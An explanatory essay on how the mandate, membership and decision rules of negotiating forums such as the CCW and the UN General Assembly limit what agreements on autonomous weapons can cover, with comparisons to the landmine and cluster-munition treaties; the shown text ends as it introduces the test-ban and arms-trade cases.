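# How the choice of negotiating forum limits what an AI agreement can cover

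## What a negotiating forum is and how it sets limits

A negotiating forum is any body, conference or set of talks in which an agreement takes shape. Governments negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI) in forums that include disarmament conferences in Geneva, United Nations committees, summits of large economies, trade talks, and standards bodies where company engineers do much of the drafting. No forum has authority over AI as a whole. Each has a subject it may deal with, a list of members, a way of making decisions and a usual kind of result. These are in place before anyone proposes a text, and together they limit what an agreement can cover.

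Weapons that choose their own targets are a good example. Disarmament diplomats discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems had an interim draft by the end of 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It would prohibit the use of any such weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of armed conflict, and it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. Police forces do not appear in it. Humanitarian law does not govern ordinary policing, and an opening phrase, still in the square brackets that diplomats put around disputed wording, would confine the whole definition to the scope of the CCW. (The group adopted its final report in September 2026, according to a transcript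 from the UN (2026).)

Human-rights lawyers start instead from human rights law, which, as Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out, applies in peace as well as war and so covers law enforcement too. *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the Harvard Human Rights Clinic, adds border control and lists the rights at stake: life, privacy, remedy and peaceful assembly. A text about combat would have no particular reason to cover peaceful assembly, which protects demonstrators.

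IEEE is an engineers' association that also writes technical standards. Its white paper *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* describes what defence systems must satisfy technically to meet legal requirements and who is responsible at each point from design to use, but it does not define the legal requirements themselves.

Only the diplomats' draft comes from a negotiation between states, so the comparison is between starting points. Still, an armed police drone over a protest falls outside the diplomats' draft but clearly concerns the lawyers. The engineers' paper was written for defence and applies to it only indirectly.

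### Where matter drops out

Five features of a forum set most of the limits on what an agreement can cover. The mandate is the subject that the forum has authority to deal with, under its founding treaty or the decision that opened the talks. Membership determines who takes part. The decision rule determines how much agreement is needed to adopt a text. The type of output may be a treaty, a declaration or a technical standard. Domestic reach is how far the agreement governs what a state does to people on its own territory and what private companies do there.

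The mandate sets the first limit, when states authorise the talks. In 2023 the CCW's parties gave their experts a mandate, repeated in CCW (2025), to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", which is less than a treaty text. The experts had to work "by consensus", which gave every party a veto, and "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. A delegate who wants to add policing to talks like these must first persuade the other parties that the subject belongs there. Opponents can object that it falls outside the forum's mandate without having to defend police use of the weapons.

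States also bargain over mandates, however, so a forum's limits can change. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Council was considering a study of new military technologies. Egypt wanted it "limited to the civilian field only", according to a summary of the session by the Geneva Centre (2021). The Council still requested the study of military technologies, but told its advisers to take account of the discussions under way in humanitarian law (Human Rights Council, 2022). When the finished report came before the Council three years later, India reminded members of its earlier concerns (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5*, 2025). A human-rights body can therefore take up weapons if enough of its members want it to, although in this case they authorised only a study, which is much easier to authorise than a negotiation.

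Before talks begin, a forum's membership already determines whose conduct an agreement can reach and whose objections the drafters have to meet. It also affects which subjects come up, since a subject can go unraised because the governments most likely to raise it are absent. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, observe that international talks on AI had paid more attention to dangers than to benefits, and suggest that this may reflect how few policymakers from poorer countries took part in the prominent ones. In those countries the discussion had centred more on development.

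The decision rule matters when participants adopt a text. Under consensus, a text passes only if no participant objects. (Standards bodies use the word more loosely.) Under two-thirds voting, a text passes when two thirds of the states voting agree, and states that voted against it may still stay out of the treaty. Consensus tends to weaken a text phrase by phrase, because a holdout can name the words it wants removed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a CCW night session that November replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions" between two o'clock and half past three, reportedly at Russia's insistence. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), from the legal news service Jurist, also reports that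 the 128 parties ended with a mandate to "elaborate".

The type of output matters when states decide whether to join. A treaty is a binding written agreement that creates legal duties only for the states that consent to it. A protocol is a treaty attached to an earlier treaty. It usually has its own list of parties, so a state can join the original treaty without joining the protocol. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and procedures and leaves the detailed rules to protocols. The CCW is a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons.

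Soft law means principles, codes and declarations that states endorse without taking on a legal duty. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes these norms as less strictly specified and less enforceable than hard law, but still able to carry force and win acceptance. A technical standard is a specification that companies adopt voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it.

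Making an agreement binding narrows what it can cover, because some governments that would endorse a sentence in a declaration will refuse the same sentence in a treaty, or insist on weakening it first. Many treaties also allow reservations, by which a state joins but exempts itself from a clause, so two parties to the same treaty can have different duties. A declaration avoids these problems, but it gives nobody a legal claim when a government ignores it.

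Domestic reach matters at the last stage, when duties have to take effect inside a country. A treaty binds states, and it usually affects a company or a police officer only through national law. The CCW experts' draft does require states to suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". But this duty applies to breaches of international law involving the weapons the draft covers, so it does little for someone the police stop in peacetime.

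Governments often resist rules that would apply inside their borders long before any duty could take effect. When UN members negotiated a programme on the illicit trade in small arms in 2001, the American official John Bolton set out five red lines. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Goals at the 2018 Review Conference* lists them, including no constraints on legal trade and manufacturing and no prohibition of civilian possession. The United States got its way on those points and in return accepted a continuing process, a political one rather than a treaty. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that shares Bolton's dislike of the whole process, regrets even that concession. Civilian gun ownership was excluded during the negotiations because of where the rule would have applied.

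### Subject coverage and participation

An agreement can be broad in subject coverage, which is the range of activities, uses and actors its text reaches, or in participation, which is the set of states it binds or that have endorsed it. A forum can often widen one only by narrowing the other, because every added subject gives some government a reason to stay out, and a new participant may object to some subject.

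Suppose that sixty states would accept a ban on autonomous weapons in war, but only twenty-five of them would also accept it for their police. A forum limited to war could get a narrower rule that all sixty accept, while one that had to cover both uses would get a wider rule with only twenty-five states. The better agreement depends on where one expects the harm and on whether the states that matter most are among the sixty. The number of members is not enough to judge by, because even a ban joined by every country without such weapons may change very little.

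Klein and Patrick treat this as a reason to use several forums at once. They argue that some problems need a body with universal membership, while others are manageable only in a small coalition whose members share aims or have the relevant technology. This approach is sensible, but it leaves everyone outside a small coalition without rules on the subjects that coalition handles.

### Why states pick one forum over another

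Much of the research on the choice of forum dates from the 2000s and concerns trade and intellectual property. Its central term, "regime complex", comes from Raustiala and Victor's 2004 article *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. A regime is a set of agreed rules and procedures on some subject, usually built around a treaty. A regime complex is "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that govern one issue. The important word is "nonhierarchical", which means that none of these institutions can overrule another.

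Their case was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. In 1983 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which was open to all states and dominated by developing countries, declared these resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States wanted private rights over improved plants, and pressed for them in the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). There it could tie intellectual property, which most developing countries thought would hurt them, to market access, which they wanted. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, requires WTO members to protect new plant varieties. Developing countries meanwhile used the talks on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which had begun as a conservation project, to claim a share of the profits from plants found on their territory.

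Raustiala and Victor conclude that states choosing a forum consider how hard it is to enter, who its members are, and what other issues they could trade against there. Membership also includes which ministry each government sends. In one of their comparisons, the biodiversity convention and the WTO had broadly the same member states, yet their rules partly undercut each other. Environment ministries dominated the biodiversity talks, which campaign groups attended, while finance and trade ministers ran the WTO, which campaign groups could barely enter.

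The WTO talks also eased some of the tension between coverage and participation. Governments that might well have refused an agreement on plant patents alone stayed in the deal for market access. Loose drafting also helped. Negotiators who could not agree on patents let each country choose between patents and an "effective" system of its own, and postponed the argument to a review four years later. Raustiala and Victor found this to be typical of large negotiations with a public deadline, which produce a text but a vague one. Specialised forums moved quickly when the main players agreed and were inactive when they did not.

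Alter and Meunier (2007), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, distinguish three strategies that commentators often lump together. Forum shopping is choosing the venue most likely to give a favourable decision on a particular problem. Strategic inconsistency is creating a contrary rule in a parallel forum to undermine the original. Regime shifting is more ambitious and aims to reshape the wider system of rules. Their account of it draws on the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, who studied how developing countries responded after richer states outmanoeuvred them at the WTO. Developing countries turned to bodies with other priorities, such as the World Health Organization, and encouraged them to pronounce on the balance between intellectual property and public health. They then took those pronouncements back to the WTO and argued for exceptions. They did not loosen TRIPS in any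 fundamental way, but they kept more flexibility than American and European rights holders would have liked. Forum shifting is a useful general term for moving an issue from one forum to another to get a different result, whichever strategy is behind it.

A government may also choose a forum based on the precedent it would set there. In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, Busch (2007) argues that a country with a trade complaint considers the precedent as well as the ruling. It may sue at the WTO, where the precedent will affect all its trading partners, or under a regional agreement, where it will affect only a few. If the precedent could later be used against it, it may not sue at all. Busch is writing about litigation rather than treaty drafting, but the reasoning seems to transfer. A state that wants to restrain one rival, but fears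 a general rule that would also restrain itself elsewhere, has reason to prefer bilateral talks to a world conference.

Alter and Meunier report that the political scientist Christina Davis suspects states have this kind of choice less often than scholars imagine. In *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, Davis (2009) also describes how the WTO's own rules steer the most difficult trade issues into the WTO, while states settle easier ones elsewhere. A forum that receives the hardest problems will tend to have the worst record, whatever its procedures.

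It is hard to blame a thin agreement on the forum where states negotiated it, because the governments may have wanted little and chosen a forum they could rely on to deliver little. Alter and Meunier do not expect overlapping institutions to make a meaningful difference where states already agree on the problem and the remedy. The more convincing evidence comes from cases where roughly the same states negotiate in a different forum, as happened with seeds, or where a proposal fails in one forum and then passes in another.

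## Autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons both in the CCW, which meets in Geneva and decides by consensus, and in the UN General Assembly, which meets in New York and decides by vote. Most of the same states sit in both, so comparing the results gives a fair idea of each forum's effect. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Three weeks later, the CCW's 128 parties met and could not agree to negotiate.

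### How the convention works

The CCW's five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state becomes a party to the convention by accepting at least two of them. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the blinding-laser protocol, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). That protocol, from 1995, is an encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons, because states banned the lasers before any army had used them. The parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

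The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years, an interval that CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) traces back to the first review conference. The 2016 conference created the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. Its members are government delegations, not independent specialists, and any party may take part. The group writes a report but cannot adopt a treaty, and the parties decide what to do with the report. One government can therefore block a new protocol at three points, because consensus is needed when the parties give the group its mandate, when the group adopts its report, and when the parties adopt the protocol.

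The convention covers weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, two tests drawn from international humanitarian law. Article 1 limits the treaty to armed conflicts as the Geneva Conventions define them, which at first meant mainly wars between states. In 2001 the parties amended it to cover civil wars but not riots or "isolated and sporadic acts of violence", which police normally handle.

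The parties could perhaps get around this limit with a protocol that also covers police use, since the 2001 amendment allows later protocols to set a different scope. But all of them would have to agree, and the mandates they have given so far favour a narrower scope. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the first mandate, in 2013, placed the discussion "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention", and CCW documents show almost the same phrase in the 2023 mandate. A government that does not want to discuss its border guards can cite this wording.

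### What the draft leaves out

In 2024 the Dutch chair of the expert group (GGE on LAWS) introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The version dated 18 December 2025 is written for "parties to an armed conflict". It would prohibit using autonomous weapons to attack civilians or in situations where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. It also recommends measures such as keeping each weapon within a defined perimeter and restricting it to military objects.

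A state might install a gun tower on a quiet border to identify and fire on people who cross at night. Outside armed conflict, there are no military objects to restrict the tower to and no combatants to distinguish from civilians. The draft has no rule on whether the border force may switch the tower on, or whether police may use such a weapon.

Adding the word "police" to the draft would not close this gap, because the law on killing differs so much between war and peace. In war, a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who poses no immediate threat, and proportionality means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Under human rights law, the police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and proportionality means weighing the force against the threat that the targeted person poses. A machine could therefore comply fully with the law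 of war and still violate human rights law every time it fired. A text that covered both war and policing would need two sets of rules, and the second would come from human rights law, which the CCW's parties have never asked their experts to develop.

The December draft does not mention human rights, but it calls for human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), and it would oblige states to suppress violations of "international law, including IHL". Human rights law is part of international law, so a lawyer could have argued that these clauses covered some human rights duties. The experts removed the basis for that argument when they adopted their final report on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch says that this version narrows the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone.

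Coverage of development and transfer is more mixed. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use in compliance with humanitarian law. A state could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. It also had to take the draft's rules into account in "design, development, and use". The limit on transfers depended on the weapon, not the buyer, so if a sentry gun could be used lawfully on some battlefield, the draft did not restrict its sale to a police force or to a government with a record of shooting protesters. The final report is weaker here too, since Human Rights Watch found that it had dropped the references to design and development.

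The final report also omits the December draft's call for "due regard for ethical considerations" in the chain of command. Human Rights Watch lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the other deletions, and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Some of the deletions were made before September. At the chair's January consultation on the December draft, participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had already gone, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a later Washington Post story that attributed the removal of several safeguards to American and Russian negotiators, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks.

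According to 日本時事新聞, the experts' final report still contains provisions on human command, limits on the targets, duration and area of an operation, an ability to switch the weapon off where feasible, and precautions against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily. Under the report, responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to a machine. Its definition of the weapons excludes any system where the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

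Before the last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule confining the rest to objects that are military by nature (ICRC 2026). Afterwards, 日本時事新聞 reports, it complained that the experts had agreed on no substantive prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. In the ICRC's account, a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. If that is right, the draft is thin even on a subject within the CCW's mandate, because the decision rule narrowed it.

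### From discussion to elements, 2013 to 2025

The parties' successive mandates differed mostly in their verbs. In 2013 the parties authorised informal meetings "to discuss" the questions these weapons raise, and they met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The expert group that followed had a mandate to explore options and agree on recommendations. By 2019 it had produced eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed. One principle is that the CCW is an appropriate forum for the subject because it seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

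Many governments hoped to start negotiations on a protocol at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but several military powers would not accept that. The conference instead instructed the experts to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", in a mandate reproduced in GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The mandate allowed the experts to use the existing protocols as an example. Supporters of a treaty could cite this mention of the protocols, but it did not commit anyone else to a treaty.

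The experts had two weeks of meetings in 2022 to carry out the mandate. The first week began on 7 March, less than a fortnight after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia refused to agree to the agenda, and delegates spent much of the week in informal meetings. The dispute was unrelated to how a weapon selects its target. When decisions require consensus, a state can hold up a subject without arguing about it, because states must also agree on the agenda, the rules of procedure and who may speak.

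In 2023 the parties changed the experts' task from "possible measures" to "a set of elements of an instrument" and gave them until the end of 2026. The experts stuck closely to that wording. When the chair opened the final session, he read out the task and added, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a UN transcript. Meanwhile, the parties' own annual meeting had almost stopped functioning. Reaching Critical Will reports that the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. The president had taken the job on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and delegations skipped the general debate and went directly to the final report. They did set the dates for 2026.

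Support for a treaty still grew. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a statement for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a good enough basis for negotiations and wanted to hold them within the CCW. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number had passed 70 a year later. Human Rights Watch counted 76 when the experts finished, including 70 that were parties to the CCW and so had a say in the decision. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, which would have been enough to open negotiations in a forum that voted by simple majority.

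### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

By the time the review conference opened on 16 November, governments had proposed three plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the parties to negotiate a protocol within a year. They wrote that open questions should be settled during the negotiations, not in another round of discussion. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, also proposed a protocol but allowed two years for it.

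The United States wanted a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 describes, it argued that governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Its timetable was the slowest of the three, with a report due in 2031.

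| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument, legal nature undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

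The parties spent the first day on procedure. Diplomats had expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights did disrupt the opening. The final document records that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and that the conference could not formally review how the convention is working, which is the purpose of a review conference.

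Estimates of support for a binding treaty varied during the week. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the halfway point, the highest precise figure. Jurist describes these as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, and this broader category probably explains part of the increase from 76 in September. Only about a dozen states backed the seven states' one-year deadline, according to Løvold, while a clear majority had initially supported Schialer's two-year deadline.

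The majority then made concessions for two days. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of Schialer's text were all in square brackets. On Friday afternoon, someone proposed a "framework protocol", although according to Løvold hardly anybody knew what that would be under a treaty that is itself a framework. The proposal became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. The question of binding force had already dropped out by the early hours of Saturday, when the final argument was largely about the choice of verb and "elaborate" replaced "negotiate".

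Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Løvold also says Russia refused the last wording, and reports corridor talk that its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. But he and Jurist also blame the United States, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. The final document does not name the objectors. Much of the bargaining was private, so outsiders have to rely on delegates who had their own reasons for favoring one version.

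Jurist reports that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. The written US position rules out a protocol. It is harder to know whether the United States would have vetoed Friday night's softer texts on its own, because it did not have to decide while Russia was objecting.

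The parties adopted a two-year mandate. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the final document, the experts are to produce, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature" that sets out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law for autonomous weapons and how to put them into practice. They are also to consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Their report, due in 2028, will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, at an estimated cost of $348,700 a year. The parties also endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed in September.

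The new mandate is some progress because it covers an instrument, while the previous one covered only the elements of an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was less sure. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that she spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

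The argument over the word "negotiate" drew most of the attention, but the new mandate also limits which subjects the talks can cover by defining the experts' task as spelling out humanitarian law. The talks will therefore not cover police and border forces until at least 2028, even if every government agrees by then that the result should be binding.

### The same weapons in the General Assembly

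Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly can discuss any subject within the UN Charter, includes all 193 UN members and adopts resolutions by vote. It began adopting resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, when the First Committee approved the first one by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. The committee's later votes were 161 to 3 in 2024, 156 to 5 in 2025 and 163 to 5 in 2026. Total support has hardly changed, but the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, was by October 2026 one of the five states against, alongside Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained in the 2026 vote.

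The General Assembly's resolutions cover more issues than anything the CCW talks in Geneva have produced. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. It also raises the risks of an arms race, a lower threshold for starting wars, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. An earlier resolution set up informal consultations, held in 2025, that were open to states outside the CCW. More than sixty UN members are outside the CCW and can attend the Geneva talks only as observers.

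Yet these meetings did not turn into negotiations, mainly because the resolutions themselves favor negotiating in the CCW. The 2025 text has a broad preamble, but it calls on the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations" and stresses the need to address the weapons in the context of that convention's objectives and purpose. The 2026 resolution is firmer, but it also asks the CCW to advance to negotiations. Even at the New York consultations, the Dutch ambassador read the Geneva mandate aloud and called it a "carefully crafted formula" (Netherlands and You, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The 163 votes are therefore evidence that most states want negotiations in the CCW. We don't know how many would vote to hold them elsewhere, because nobody has put that question to them in a resolution.

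A General Assembly resolution that proposed a rival to the CCW process would probably get fewer votes than the existing resolutions. Some governments that vote for the existing texts value the CCW itself, and the sponsors have kept their support by not proposing a rival. The Assembly could start a separate process by majority vote. So far, its members have used its wider mandate to list the problems of policing, proliferation and ethics, but have left the drafting to the CCW, which deals with almost none of them.

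### The case for staying in the CCW

The main argument for the CCW is that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India, are parties to it. In a 2024 submission to the UN, quoted by 日本時事新聞, Japan argued that rules will be effective only if all the states concerned take part, including those with the advanced technology, and that in a harsh security environment this requires consensus. The newspaper warns that if Japan's neighbours stayed out of a treaty, Japan would accept limits on its own forces while the weapons around it remained unregulated.

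That worry is reasonable, but the CCW only partly addresses it. North Korea, the neighbour Japan has the most obvious reason to fear, is not a party to the convention. CCW members also do not have to join a new protocol. If the experts wrote a strong protocol in 2028 and nobody objected, Russia and China could still decline to join it. Japan would then be in much the same position as if a treaty had been made elsewhere without them.

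States can choose which of the convention's protocols to join, so Russia does not need to block a protocol to escape it. A veto stops other states from adopting the rule under the CCW. Presumably Russia and the United States care about this because a treaty can put pressure on states that have not joined, by changing what their allies will take part in and what their own armed forces regard as normal. Consensus therefore protects them from that pressure as well as from unwanted legal duties, to the disadvantage of the other parties.

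A second argument is that the CCW weighs security against humanitarian concerns in a single process. Military advisers and lawyers examine the same text, so armed forces should be able to apply the result. Russia relied on this idea when it argued in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The drafts provide some support for the argument, as the provisions on limiting an operation's area and duration, and on training operators, seem to be written by people who know how armies function.

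Consensus favors states that are content with the present law. They lose nothing if the talks fail, so states that want new law have to keep making offers, as the majority did throughout that Friday night. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the text lost its references to ethics, to design and development, and to international law beyond the law of war. The humanitarian side seems to have received nothing in exchange except the continuation of the talks.

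The best evidence for keeping the talks in the CCW is that the United States compromised there. It had asked for a non-binding document and five more years, but it accepted a 2028 deadline and a mandate that still allows the experts to recommend a binding protocol. A treaty process outside the CCW might not have obtained even that much from Washington. But the concession commits the United States to little so far, because the experts must adopt their recommendation by consensus, and either Russia or the United States can block it.

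Governments that wanted to ban landmines, and later cluster munitions, reached a similar point in the CCW and negotiated their treaties elsewhere. Løvold argues that supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. If they leave, they will probably start from the experts' elements, which took years of work and which Human Rights Watch considers a sufficient foundation for negotiations. They would no longer face the veto, but their rules would still be restricted to armed conflict, because the elements are written in the terms of humanitarian law from the first page. Somebody would have to draft the rules for police and border guards from scratch.

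## Weapons treaties moved out of consensus forums

Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions left the CCW, and each group had a treaty in under two years. Treaties on nuclear tests and the arms trade also failed in consensus forums, and the UN General Assembly then adopted almost the same texts by vote. These cases are the best available evidence of what supporters of rules for autonomous weapons could gain or lose by leaving the CCW.

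| Subject | Under consensus | After the move | Major states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Limits on some mines, May 1996 | Complete ban, September 1997 | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States |
| Cluster munitions | No agreement to negotiate, November 2006 | Ban, May 2008 | China, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear tests | India blocked the text, August 1996 | Adopted 158 to 3, September 1996 | Not in force; India and Pakistan never signed, China and the United States never ratified |
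| Arms trade | Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text, March 2013 | Adopted 154 to 3, April 2013 | India, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear weapons | No joint declaration, May 2015 | Ban adopted 122 to 1, July 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### Landmines

The CCW's first review conference met in Vienna in autumn 1995 and needed two more sessions in Geneva to finish its work on mines, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996). On 3 May 1996 the parties adopted Amended Protocol II by consensus. It extended the existing rules on mines to civil wars and, after a long transition, banned anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find. It also required mines outside fenced, marked and monitored areas to destroy or deactivate themselves, but armies could keep using mines that met these rules.

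The consensus rule may not explain this modest result, although it is usually blamed for it. The conference president, Johan Molander of Sweden, told the closing meeting that a "probable majority" of states did not want a ban, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996). Many considered mines militarily indispensable. If Molander was right, a ban would have failed in Geneva that day even under two-thirds voting.

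Canada's solution was to change who negotiated. It invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa in October 1996, and fifty came as full participants. To participate fully, they had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, closed the meeting by asking every government to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Maslen and Herby, who both worked for the ICRC and attended the final negotiations, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that the request surprised the governments in Ottawa.

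Austria drafted the treaty and revised it after meetings in Vienna and elsewhere. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 governments present signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only governments that supported this declaration could vote at the final conference, which opened in Oslo on 1 September. Others could attend as observers.

The rules in Oslo allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus failed. According to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*, delegates adopted these rules by consensus and then never held a vote. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports that the chair could follow the majority's position without waiting for the last holdout.

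The voting rule also protected the draft from amendment. The United States wanted to keep using mines in Korea, to keep a weapon that scatters anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines, and to have a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked. African governments made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny these changes a two-thirds majority. The United States pulled out of the negotiations rather than lose a vote.

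The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September. It obliges its parties "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, but can ask for more time to clear it. Maslen and Herby describe the ban on development as the first in a humanitarian-law treaty.

Austria's first draft included a clause applying the treaty in peacetime as well as in war. Negotiators dropped it because a total ban made it unnecessary. The ban therefore prohibits border guards as well as soldiers from laying mines, without needing separate rules for them. A total ban on certain autonomous weapons would cover the police in the same way, but police use of weapons that a treaty only regulated would still need separate rules.

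Armed groups were harder to cover. Colombia and the campaigners wanted the treaty to expressly bind all sides in a conflict, but it only requires each state to suppress violations by people under its jurisdiction or control. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, armed groups used mines in ten member states, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

In December 1997, 121 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Landmine Monitor still lists twelve countries outside the treaty that produce, develop or acquire mines, or have not ruled out doing so. They include China, India, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea.

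### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The CCW's 2003 protocol on leftover explosives did not restrict the use of cluster munitions. At the 2006 review conference, a few months after Israel had used these weapons heavily in Lebanon, several governments proposed negotiating a further protocol. Other parties refused, and on the last day Norway announced that it would start talks outside the CCW.

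The Oslo process copied the landmine process. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a ban on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. After meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, the final negotiations took place in Dublin in May 2008. To take part fully, a government had to endorse a declaration committing it to negotiate from the organisers' draft. A two-thirds majority could decide matters of substance, but again nobody needed to vote. The 107 participating states adopted the treaty by acclamation on 30 May.

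The organisers rewrote the draft themselves after each conference, rather than filling it with square brackets as the CCW's parties did in November 2026. Human Rights Watch credits this approach with preventing long delays. It also gave the small group that did the drafting a good deal of power.

The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions, and assistance with any of these. Parties have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land. China, Russia and the United States stayed out, but the United States influenced the text through its allies, which obtained a clause that lets parties join military operations with states that use cluster munitions. A government can therefore affect an agreement's coverage without attending the negotiations, if some of the participants need its cooperation.

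The CCW's parties kept discussing cluster munitions until 2011, when the United States supported a draft protocol that would have banned those made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. About fifty states, many of them parties to the new ban, opposed the draft because it would have given legal approval to weapons that the ban prohibited. Without consensus, the draft failed. This time, supporters of the stronger rule used the veto, giving up a weaker rule that might have covered the largest stockpiles.

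### Nearly the same text under two rules

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties are imperfect comparisons because their organisers changed the negotiators, the draft and the voting rule at the same time. The test-ban and arms-trade treaties come closer to isolating the effect of the voting rule.

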